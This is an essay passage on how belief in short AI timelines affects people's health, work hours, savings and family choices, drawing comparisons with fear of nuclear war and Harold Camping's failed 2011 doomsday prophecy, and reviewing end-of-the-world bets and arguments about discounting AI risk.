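The forum discussions aren't a representative sample, since the people in them chose to answer, but they do suggest that people who believe in short timelines don't reliably remain childless. One of the most pessimistic contributors was expecting a baby, while a parent with a similar outlook had stopped at one child. A commenter who had seen the argument dozens of times thought it hardly mattered what anyone said, because people do what they already wanted to do and find reasons afterwards.

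## What does sustained urgency do to people's health and work?

A couple who put off having a child because of AI are treating the next few years as an exception. Many people who work on AI risk do the same when they cut back on sleep, holidays and hobbies. This does little harm if the period is short, but it can last a long time. The parent on the Effective Altruism Forum whose timeline shortened in 2020 may have been living this way for six years by now.

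People often call the result *burnout*. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines this narrowly, as the result of chronic stress at work that hasn't been managed successfully. Its three parts are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO doesn't class burnout as a medical condition and applies the term only to work. A mother who lies awake worrying about AI may be suffering badly, but she doesn't have burnout in this sense unless her job is the cause.

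Anxiety is fear of something that may happen. It can affect any part of life, and an anxious person may keep working very hard. Grief is a response to loss, including a loss that someone only expects, such as the death of a child who hasn't been born yet. Depression is a low mood or loss of interest that lasts at least two weeks and affects most of a person's life. The American Medical Association says it is important to rule out anxiety, mood disorders and adjustment disorder (an unusually strong reaction to a stressful change) before calling a problem burnout. The remedies differ, since leaving a job may end burnout but probably won't end a depression.

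### Why a near deadline can wear people out

People can rest after most deadlines pass, but a short AI timeline may keep moving back. With the constant annual hazard used earlier, someone with a five-year median who gets through five uneventful years still has a five-year median. If they put off rest until the danger is over, they could put it off indefinitely. Real forecasts move less regularly, but each revision can give people another reason to delay rest.

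Sustained urgency also makes it hard to feel that any result is enough. A nurse can finish a shift and see patients recover, while a researcher who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone can publish an excellent paper and still think the chance is 20%. Over time, people doing good work may come to feel they are achieving nothing. An evening off is also hard to justify if every hour of work might help save the world.

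Friends usually help people recover from work, but in Berkeley or London a researcher's friends and flatmates may work on the same danger and share the fear. Leaving the job could mean losing the friends too. People far from these hubs can be isolated instead. In a survey of people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, two-thirds said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected.

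All this is plausible, but no study seems to have isolated short timelines as a cause of burnout, anxiety or depression. Causation could also run the other way, as the LessWrong writer Valentine argues, if thoughts of doom attract people who are already distressed.

### What an emergency justifies

Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, kept hearing from people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she explains when this makes sense.

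The effects depend partly on how long the emergency lasts. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep, exercise and housework, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends. Salamon describes this as borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip sleep, while someone with a year will do better to sleep as usual. She notes that how long people can keep borrowing differs for each resource, but doesn't give the limits. Cleaning the kitchen can probably wait for weeks. A $5,000 credit card debt at 20% interest grows to about $12,400 in five years if the borrower repays nothing.

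It also depends on whether the person knows what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can reasonably work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Salamon thinks people without a clear plan should mostly keep up their general abilities, including their health, friendships, wide reading and practice at difficult projects. These abilities are more likely to prove useful than whatever people would gain by giving them up.

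Salamon thought that people's plans for making AI safe were poor, and that many of those burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building general abilities instead. She saw people exhausting themselves in more or less random machine learning internships, which she thought made no sense. She accepted that overwork might be worthwhile for a few people with unusually good plans, though she had doubts even about them. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Her argument relies more on the poor plans than on the dates, so the shorter forecasts since 2022 don't refute it. The argument is weaker for someone with a well-defined task, such as fixing a known security flaw before a model's release.

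If the emergency lasts for years, people lose interests as well as rest. Several people told Salamon that effective altruism or AI safety work had left them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. She thinks this also harms the work, because exhausted people notice fewer new things and respond less well to later problems. She especially opposed setting aside romance or children because of AI risk, since she suspected that people who abandon their deepest personal goals, even temporarily, become less able to care about anything. She called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify, and based it on personal experience and observation.

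An emergency can also do people good by making them notice what they care about. Salamon suggests judging its effect by what they do next. If they exercise, make friends and try new things, the alarm has probably helped. If they rely on stimulants, live in an unpleasant house and say they have no time for textbooks, they are getting more done now at the expense of what they can do later.

A later reviewer of the post on LessWrong realised that they found emergencies attractive because they remove awkward choices. In a fire, the only thing to do is put it out. The reviewer also concluded that real emergencies are rarer than they had thought, since anyone who can convince others that their cause is an emergency quickly gets a lot of help. Both points are reasons for people to check whether they are working late because the task needs it, though neither shows that the danger from AI is exaggerated.

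### Do longer hours produce more?

The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. Early in the war, men there commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee set up to study the workers' health recorded their hours and output, mostly in 1916. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed 122 of these weekly records from four groups of workers in one large factory. The groups included about 100 women who shaped fuse parts on lathes and 56 men who did heavier work. Weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5.

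Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as they would have in 56. The curve implies that at the peak, working 29% longer than 49 hours produced only about 14% more. A simpler estimate from the same data, quoted in soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, is lower, with 10% more time above 49 hours adding less than 2% to output, and the true effect could be zero.

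For the same number of hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks when people also worked on Sunday. Six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, with 22 fewer hours of work. A follow-up study, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), looked at neighbouring weeks to test whether a long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next one.

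The limits on output may have been stricter than these numbers show, because workers who fell ill from long hours dropped out of the records. But among 43 women doing a different job, output rose in proportion to hours across the whole range, although most of them worked 45 hours or less.

A modern study found a much smaller effect. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working hours and productivity*, compared the same call centre agents across days and weeks when they worked more or fewer hours. Agents took longer per call when they worked more, but working 10% more hours still meant handling about 9% more calls. Most of the agents worked part-time, so the result is weak evidence about sixty-hour weeks. Neither study assigned hours at random.

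No comparable study seems to exist for AI research. A tired researcher might do better than a tired lathe operator because the work is more interesting, or worse because one bad decision about what to study can waste months. Some people at AI companies work longer hours than anyone in Pencavel's data. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say major pushes can last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week.

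### When does a sprint pay off?

Suppose someone working at a sustainable pace produces 1 unit of work a year, while someone who sprints produces 1.2 units a year for two years, then breaks down and produces 0.5 a year from then on. After two years, the sprinter is ahead by 2.4 units to 2. The steady worker then gains half a unit a year on the sprinter and catches up 2.8 years after the start. Over five years, the sprinter produces 3.9 units and the steady worker 5.

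Sprinting is even harder to justify if the date is uncertain. With a constant annual hazard, sprinting produces more than steady work only if the median date is less than about 1.1 years away. The table shows the sprinter's output as a share of the steady worker's.

| Years until the deadline | Date certain | Date uncertain, with this median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120% | 103% |
| 2 | 120% | 85% |
| 5 | 78% | 67% |
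| 10 | 64% | 59% |

Even if the median estimate for AI's arrival is two years away, the work may go on for decades, and the sprinter would do all the later work at half the normal rate. Uncertainty about the date therefore counts against a sprint, just as it counted in favour of degrees and training.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends mostly on how likely a breakdown is and how long recovery takes. If the sprinter breaks down but recovers fully within about ten months, they stay ahead. If a breakdown is only a possibility, and a sprinter who avoids one returns to a normal pace after two years, sprinting is worthwhile over five years as long as the chance of a breakdown is below about 27%. Nobody has good estimates of either the chance or the recovery time for people who work on AI.

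The 20% gain could also be too high. In Pencavel's data, a worker could produce 20% more by going from 40 hours to 48, but nobody already working 49 hours could get that much by working longer. So a person with a relaxed schedule may be able to do more for years without a breakdown, while someone who already works 60 hours would probably get little more done by adding hours.

### How are people who work on AI doing?

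The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team, which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It covered 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. The median respondent reported six different psychological problems. Of those surveyed, 52% said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

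| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning but struggled to rest, stay motivated and limit their work. The sample is small and includes people whose causes have no deadline, and people with problems may have been more likely to respond. Fear of death was the least common problem listed, which suggests that the prospect of extinction was not the main source of distress.

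Similar numbers appear in other demanding jobs. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety also have the insecure careers that are common in universities. They move between fellowships that last a few months and have to apply again after each one. Much of the burnout could come from these pressures rather than from short timelines.

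Lenny's Newsletter (2026) surveyed tech workers in general and found that burnout had risen sharply within a year. The share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% to 54.7%, according to Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), a Chinese summary that puts the number of respondents at about 6,000. The 54.7% figure is close to the 59% in Greenberg's survey, although the questions probably differed. The tech workers worried most about having to do more work for the same pay, a concern that doesn't require believing in transformative AI.

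For the AI companies and government institutes, there are only individual reports. After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that people still there were frightened too, according to *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026). The Korean newspaper ETNews says the Financial Times reported in September that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties. Neither report shows how common such distress is or whether it is more common than in other stressful jobs.

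Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July that she was leaving because of prolonged stress and poor health. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and felt she could no longer keep up with the pace of a startup. Commercial competition can lead people to work at that pace even if they expect AI to go well.

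However, most respondents to the 2022 survey of the effective altruism movement, the largest of its kind, said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. People who left because it made them miserable are less likely to have answered. Still, someone who was lonely and frightened before may be better off with colleagues and something useful to do.

### AI anxiety in therapy

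By October 2026, Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, was regularly hearing fears about AI, even from clients who don't work in technology, according to *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), an article in The Week that draws on New York Times reporting. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread".

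Therapists see people who have chosen to seek help, so their accounts can't show how many others feel this way. Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, ran a survey in September and reported that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The company has a commercial interest in the result and wrote the article about the survey itself, *Survey* (2026), which the Seattle television station KIRO 7 put on its website. The article covers fears about jobs, privacy and climate change as well as existential dread, so the figure doesn't show how many people expect AI to end their lives soon.

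A study could separate the effect of timelines by following people in similar jobs who have different forecasts, or by surveying the same people before and after their forecasts change. The sudden changes in forecasts in November 2026 would have been a good opportunity for a study already under way. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs mental health programmes for people in effective altruism, launched a community survey in February 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results yet.

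### What helps?

The treatment with the best evidence is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Many randomised trials support it for anxiety disorders and depression, though not specifically for people who fear AI. A client can work on a habit such as reading forecasts until three in the morning whatever the chance of extinction is, so the therapist doesn't have to persuade them that the danger is imaginary.

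Rethink Wellbeing offers a group programme called the CBT Lab. According to its own summary, participants in one year reported a 16% increase in wellbeing, 20–30% fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, and productivity gains equal to about eight extra working hours a week. These results are self-reported, and many participants would have improved anyway because people often sign up when they feel at their worst. The programme still looks promising, and it is currently free for participants because a grant pays for it.

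Changing working conditions may matter as much as helping individual workers. A 2026 workplace survey of 4,375 responses from 77 organisations, described by Engage for Success, linked wellbeing closely to workload, leadership and relations within teams. Only 27% of respondents reported favourable conditions for a sustainable workload. Tech workers in the Lenny's Newsletter survey were also less burned out when they had effective managers. Both findings are correlations, and burned-out people may judge their managers more harshly. Managers who want to act on these findings could limit hours during a push, agree an end date before it starts, and give everyone time off afterwards.

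Most other suggestions are untested for this kind of worry. The Thriveworks article recommends keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and spending time on human experiences. People in the AI safety community have proposed peer support groups, sports teams, therapists who already understand the field, and less admiration for people who work extreme hours. These ideas are fairly easy to try and seem unlikely to do harm. Salamon's advice to keep one's hobbies and friendships is also untested, but Pencavel's findings about Sundays at least suggest that a weekly day off reduces output little or not at all.

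Some of the available help goes unused. One directory for the effective altruism community lists about 80 therapists and coaches. A coach who has worked with the community for nearly five years wrote that they had received perhaps a dozen enquiries outside conferences in that time, and had taken on fewer than half of those people as clients.

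## How did people behave when they expected nuclear war or a prophesied end?

No study seems to have followed people with short AI timelines long enough to see how their choices turned out. But people have expected catastrophe before, and researchers and reporters recorded what some of them did with their savings and jobs. These cases are evidence about how people act on such a belief, but they can't settle whether today's fears about AI are correct, because the reasons for those fears are different.

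### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, according to Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992). Nate Soares now gives similar odds that humanity will be gone in ten years. The two beliefs aren't equivalent, because a world war might leave many people alive and money still useful. But under the earlier pension model (with γ = 2 and no other income in old age), someone in 1983 who assumed that a war would kill most people or make money useless would do best to save only about half the normal amount for a retirement 30 years away.

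In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod tested whether Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. He added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for explaining how much people save. He tried different measures, including press coverage of nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. With every measure, a greater threat went with a lower rate of private saving, and the effect was large and statistically significant. He suggested that the fear might also have changed interest rates, share prices and how much people invested in education.

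Slemrod didn't consider these tests conclusive. The editors had moved the clock only eleven times since 1947, so he had few changes to study, and taxes, inflation and state pensions also changed over those decades. The clock also reflects the opinion of a few editors, and households may have believed something different. In a follow-up, *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (1994), Bruce Russett and several colleagues added opinion polls on what the public expected. They found that expecting war reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

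By 1989, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war had fallen to 29%. The US personal saving rate also fell during the 1980s, though it should have risen if fear of war were the main influence on saving. Rising house and share prices could have hidden the effect of fading fear, since people who feel richer tend to save less. Such influences are hard to separate in national totals.

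Russett and Slemrod compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save and more likely to draw down their savings or borrow. Their saving had also fallen more, or risen less, than other people's, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

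This is better evidence that the belief itself matters, but people's fears were not randomly assigned. Someone who finds it hard to save may welcome a reason not to, and so be more willing to tell a pollster that war is coming. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. According to a research grant summary published by Grantome, Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialised world. That fits the theory, but Americans also differ from Germans or the Japanese in many other ways that affect saving.

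Most people who feared nuclear war probably changed little about how they lived. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found a large gap between what people believed about nuclear war and what they felt or did about it. The same may be true of the many Americans who tell pollsters they are worried about AI.

### Five dollars now or $500 later

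Harold Camping, a retired civil engineer who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, taught that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. God would take true believers to heaven that day and destroy the world by fire on October 21. In *May 21st Movement*, a history of the episode, Sarno (2021) estimates that Camping had perhaps three to five thousand dedicated followers, from bakers to university professors, with engineers overrepresented.

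Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) tested the belief with real money in *The economics of faith*. They offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The later payment would come after May 21, so a follower who was certain of the date should have taken the $5 however large the other sum was. Nearly all of the followers took the $5. The comparison group, Seventh-day Adventists, also expect Christ to return but didn't accept Camping's date, and they were generally willing to wait for much less than $500.

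For someone who isn't desperate for cash, choosing $5 now over $500 in a month makes sense only if they think the chance of being able to use the later money is below about 1%. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that followers were pretending, or just repeating the prophecy to please their friends. They might have doubted that the researchers would ever pay, but the Adventists had the same reason for doubt and still chose to wait.

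Taking the $5 doesn't quite prove that a follower was certain. Augenblick and colleagues model faith as something people want to have, following Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is worthwhile because the possible reward is so great. A follower with private doubts could therefore still take the $5, because accepting money to be paid in June would feel like a failure of faith. The experiment also involved only a few dozen people.

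The same offer would be almost useless for testing whether someone sincerely believes in short AI timelines. Even at Soares's odds, the chance of extinction in any four weeks is about 0.5%, so a person who would otherwise be happy to wait should want only about three extra cents to postpone a $5 payment that long. To postpone it ten years, they should want $10. An experiment on AI beliefs would therefore need payments years apart. For now, the best evidence of sincerity comes from decisions that require sacrifice, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation.

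### What Camping's followers gave up

The day after the prophecy failed, KUNC's *Doomsday Believers Cope With An Intact World* (2011) reported that many believers had left jobs and families and given their savings to Family Radio. MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (2011) reported that some also donated college funds. A New York transit driver quit to hand out leaflets in Laos. GOOD's *I Don't Understand How Rapture Believers Are Taking It* describes Robert Fitzpatrick, a 60-year-old retired transport worker who spent almost $150,000 of his savings on advertisements.

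The best account of what happened next is Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*. Its reporter got to know about a dozen believers beforehand and stayed in touch for a year with those who would still talk. One engineer had spent most of his retirement savings, well over half a million dollars, on newspaper advertisements and a camper van painted with warnings. A younger engineer had given up a job he loved at a Fortune 500 company. A musician had quit his job, abandoned music and put his life on hold for four years, losing friends as a result.

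The followers seem to have spent very little of this money on enjoying the last few months. They were trying to warn people, which makes them more like Jeff Kaufman, who gives his money away while he thinks it can still help, than like someone taking the trip to Italy early. They expected money to be useless within weeks, so by their own forecast they gave up almost nothing by donating it. Camping had told them not to sell their belongings or burn bridges, but anyone who fully believed him about the date had no reason to follow that advice. Family Radio didn't follow it either, and ended up deep in debt after spending at least $5 million on billboards.

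How well people could recover depended on what they had given up and how old they were. An engineer in his twenties can probably find another job. At a 4% withdrawal rate, Fitzpatrick's $150,000 would have provided $6,000 a year in retirement, and the older engineer's $500,000 about $20,000. Neither man had many working years left to replace the money. These are the most striking cases, and nobody has counted how many of the several thousand followers lost their savings or found work again. Some people clearly lost little. Fewer than a quarter of the paid staff at Family Radio's headquarters attended Camping's Bible fellowship or even accepted his teaching, so most had no reason to give up anything.

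### Does belief harden when a prophecy fails?

Two days after the prediction failed, Camping announced that the date had been right and that the judgment had been spiritual and therefore invisible, according to KBIA's *Doomsday Redux* (2011). Many followers accepted this and waited for October.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, she reported another message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. By the book's account, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts.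 The book explains this as an example of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. It argues that people who had sacrificed too much to admit a mistake would relieve this discomfort by persuading others that they had been right.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from newly unsealed archives that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading member, sent out a letter in August 1954. The book says that no editor published it, but a magazine printed it in September. The researchers' own notes from before the flood date describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers.

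The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken, who had joined under false pretences, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken went back inside and declared his faith restored. Martin had been in despair, and she wrote the message that the flood had been called off only after Riecken's declaration.

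The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly adds that later researchers who studied other failed prophecies, including several among Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that recruitment or enthusiasm fell.

Kelly's evidence about recruitment before the prophecy failed is very strong, because much of it comes from the researchers themselves. The evidence that everyone stopped believing is weaker. It relies partly on what people didn't write later, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. They and Martin dropped the date but kept most of the ideas behind it, including their belief in messages from aliens. Discrediting one case also doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance, which many laboratory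 studies have tested since. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* includes objections to Kelly along these lines. Some movements also survive a failed prophecy, as when the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of the Millerites, who had expected Christ to return in 1844.

Camping's followers fit neither story neatly. Religion Dispatches found that those with less at stake were more likely to give up and return to normal life, while those who had risked almost everything looked for a new interpretation. Festinger would have predicted that, but they didn't recruit harder. Many concluded that God had stopped saving people on May 21, so they had nobody left to convert, and they waited quietly for the second date, October 21. Some stopped believing after that date passed. A father of three, who had apologised to his friends in May and then started to believe again, decided that he had been part of a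 cult.

Another follower, the young engineer who had left his Fortune 500 job, instead misremembered how certain he had been. He had insisted beforehand that there was no possibility of error, but afterwards he said he had never claimed to be certain. He seemed genuinely surprised when the reporter read him the transcript. Anyone making a large decision because of an AI forecast could guard against this by writing down at the time their probabilities and what would change them.

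### How far does the comparison go?

The comparison with AI works best for personal losses. People can't recover money they gave away or years they spent out of work, whether the forecast came from scripture or a statistical model. Commitment can also affect how people treat new evidence. Someone who has left university, moved to Berkeley and made all their friends in AI safety has more to lose by deciding that AI is 30 years away than someone who paused their pension contributions for a year.

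The forecasts differ greatly in certainty. The young engineer told the reporter that 99.9% certainty wouldn't have been enough, because it would have left room for error. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier this year left a 10% chance that the wait would be longer than 25 years. Unlike a Camping follower, a person who takes that chance seriously has a reason to keep some savings.

AI forecasters also change their minds before a deadline passes, sometimes moving to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. The AI Futures Project's revisions followed measurements of how fast AI systems were improving. Camping, who had already been wrong about 1994, calculated his dates from numbers in the Bible, so no observation in 2010 could have shown a follower that May 21 was a year too early. Believers found his proofs convincing partly because they were so intricate, which made them hard to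 summarise or refute. Similarly, most people who act on an AI forecast can't check the model behind it.

Fear of nuclear war is the closer parallel, since it concerned a real technology and came without a fixed date. The absence of a world war by 1993 doesn't show that the 52% were foolish. An event with even odds fails to happen half the time. A record of past predictions of extinction is also bound to contain only failures, because nobody would be left to write down a success. (That doesn't excuse failed predictions of transformative AI, which people could survive and check.)

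A practical disadvantage of a probabilistic forecast is that it's harder to prove wrong than a dated prophecy. On May 22, 2011, every follower knew that the visible rapture they expected had not come, and some could start asking for their jobs back. But if someone gives AI a 50% chance of transforming the world by 2030 and 2031 begins normally, their forecast still won't have been clearly wrong. They could go on postponing a pension or a family for years without ever having to admit a mistake.

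## Are these choices reasonable, or do they do lasting damage?

Some of Harold Camping's followers lost their retirement savings because they believed his false forecast, and critics worry that believing in short AI timelines will do similar harm. People who have changed their lives because of AI reply that they are only doing what their beliefs imply.

The clearest case is Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and, Gioino reports, thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. If he said this in public while paying into a pension as usual, listeners could fairly wonder whether he meant it. He also has a precedent in the RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war. According to Mowshowitz's 2023 advice for people worried about AI, they paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. Mowshowitz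 thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster.

Having to act on a forecast forces people to ask how much of it they really accept. But acting consistently with a belief doesn't make it true, and a person can also become consistent by dropping the belief.

People who think they may have few years left also value those years more. Jiao, the student finishing a degree in Chicago, compares the feeling to the weeks before moving abroad, when people start to notice the inside jokes in a friendship, and writes, "I live more, because I expect this moment to end soon." Jiao stayed enrolled, so it is possible to value the present this way and still plan for the future.

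Carrying on as normal is also a bet. Someone who puts 15% of their pay into a pension for ten years gives up a year and a half of pay for an old age they may not have. Most people never notice they are making this bet, because everyone around them makes it and nobody asks them to justify it.

Mowshowitz doubts that living for the moment works for long. He thinks it can be fun for a week or a month, perhaps a year, before it feels empty and the person starts to dread the future. He favours doing the most important things on a bucket list early, and admits that other people may be different from him.

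### Betting on the end of the world

Critics often challenge people who expect extinction to bet on it. Nobody would be alive to collect on an ordinary bet, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he was trying to exploit that record to keep the world from ending.

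Doubling money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. The deal is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone fears AI. Someone unworried about AI who expected shares to return 7% a year after inflation could take the $100, turn it into $241, pay Caplan $200 and keep $41. Someone terrified of AI who could borrow from a bank at 3% after inflation should turn Caplan down, because the bank charges less interest and its loan would also go unpaid if everyone died.

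*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a shorter and more revealing bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19–26% a year, depending on when in 2026 the bet began. Unless he has an exceptional investment in mind, this makes financial sense only if he puts the chance of extinction by then at roughly 40–50% or more. Even then, an ordinary loan would probably be cheaper, so he may also be paying for publicity.

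An earlier and larger bet supports that reading. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, Colbourn's opponent put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year and wanted to win money for animal welfare. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. When a commenter suggested a smaller stake, someone who appears to be Colbourn replied that only a significant sum would have an impact, and that he had offered to go up to $250,000.

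Caplan also says he has never met anyone who expected AI doom and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. How fair this criticism is depends on the odds of doom. A person who borrows $100,000 at 8% and repays everything after ten years owes about $216,000. At Soares's even odds of extinction, the average repayment is about $108,000, which works out to less than 1% interest a year. At 20% odds, the average interest is 5.6% a year, which few people would consider a bargain. Even Soares would have an even chance of owing the full $216,000, and might reasonably not want to take that risk. He also wants to prevent extinction, and a spending spree wouldn't help him do that.

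Mowshowitz calls this kind of challenge a "gotcha" when people use it against someone who only says that the world might end. He thinks it invites listeners to conclude wrongly that they can ignore a danger if nobody will stake everything on it.

Bets on economic growth avoid the problem of collecting winnings. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August agreement in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance above 20%, so accepting it doesn't show whether someone thinks the chance is 25% or 100%. The bet also doesn't test fear of extinction, but it shows that informed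 people on both sides will risk money on whether the economy stays ordinary.

### Is the risk too small to change a life for?

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued the opposite, that AI risk shouldn't much affect anyone's life plan. It first argued that people are very receptive to the idea that the end is near. Young people already say they won't have children because climate change will end the world, which the writer thought very unlikely. Someone who thinks "we're all doomed" may have picked up that feeling from other people and mistaken it for a reasoned conclusion.

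The writer then argued that forecasting is harder than it looks. Effective altruists had learned from studying charities that programmes that seem sure to work often fail, and that even the results of careful randomised trials may not replicate. Predictions about future technology rest on much weaker evidence than a trial provides, so the writer thought readers should discount them heavily.

The post started from Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, which Ord said could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The writer divided this by five, to 2%, because a surprise such as a great war, a terrible pandemic or a breakthrough in another field could prove any detailed prediction wrong. By the writer's figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a car crash, 1.5% of dying from an opioid overdose and 14% of dying from cancer.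 The risk of heroin addiction doesn't stop people from having children, even though some children do become addicted. The writer admitted that the risk from AI felt higher than 2% after reading LessWrong late at night and lower on a sunny day.

A commenter noticed that the title seemed to introduce an argument for keeping one's plans even if the risk was high, while the post mostly argued that the risk was low. But the pension model used earlier suggests that the conclusion would hold even if the risk were higher. If only extinction can make savings worthless, a 2% chance of it before retirement reduces the best level of saving by 0.5%. A 10% chance reduces it by about 3%, and a 30% chance, the top of Ord's range, by about 9%.

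The division by five is harder to defend. The writer conceded that it can't apply to every possible outcome at once, since the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Someone has to choose which outcome to treat as far-fetched. Choosing extinction cuts Ord's 10% to 2%. But "humanity gets through the century without an AI catastrophe" is also a prediction, and dividing its 90% by five would leave 18%.

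Recent experience doesn't favour the discount either. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November had very little chance under the AI Futures Project's model, and dividing by five would have made that forecast worse. One surprise can't settle whether the rule is good in general, but when AI progress has surprised people, it has often been faster than they expected.

The time frames have also become shorter. The writer's 2% was for a century. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A reader who divided that figure by five would still get a risk of over 2%, but in ten years instead of a hundred. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

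The 2022 post mostly leaves out a future in which AI transforms the economy and nobody dies. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A student who believes this estimate has a reason to reconsider a degree even if the chance of extinction is zero. The pension model cuts contributions by nearly half for a saver who has only a 14% chance of an ordinary old age, as in the earlier mixed forecast. The post's advice is still good for people who fear only extinction, but it doesn't cover what to do if they expect to lose their livelihood.

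### A sense of doom that keeps rising

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) is less about the probabilities than about how the fear feels. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, compared talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He predicted that in 2028 people would admit AGI was taking a little longer than they had thought, and then say it was just around the corner.

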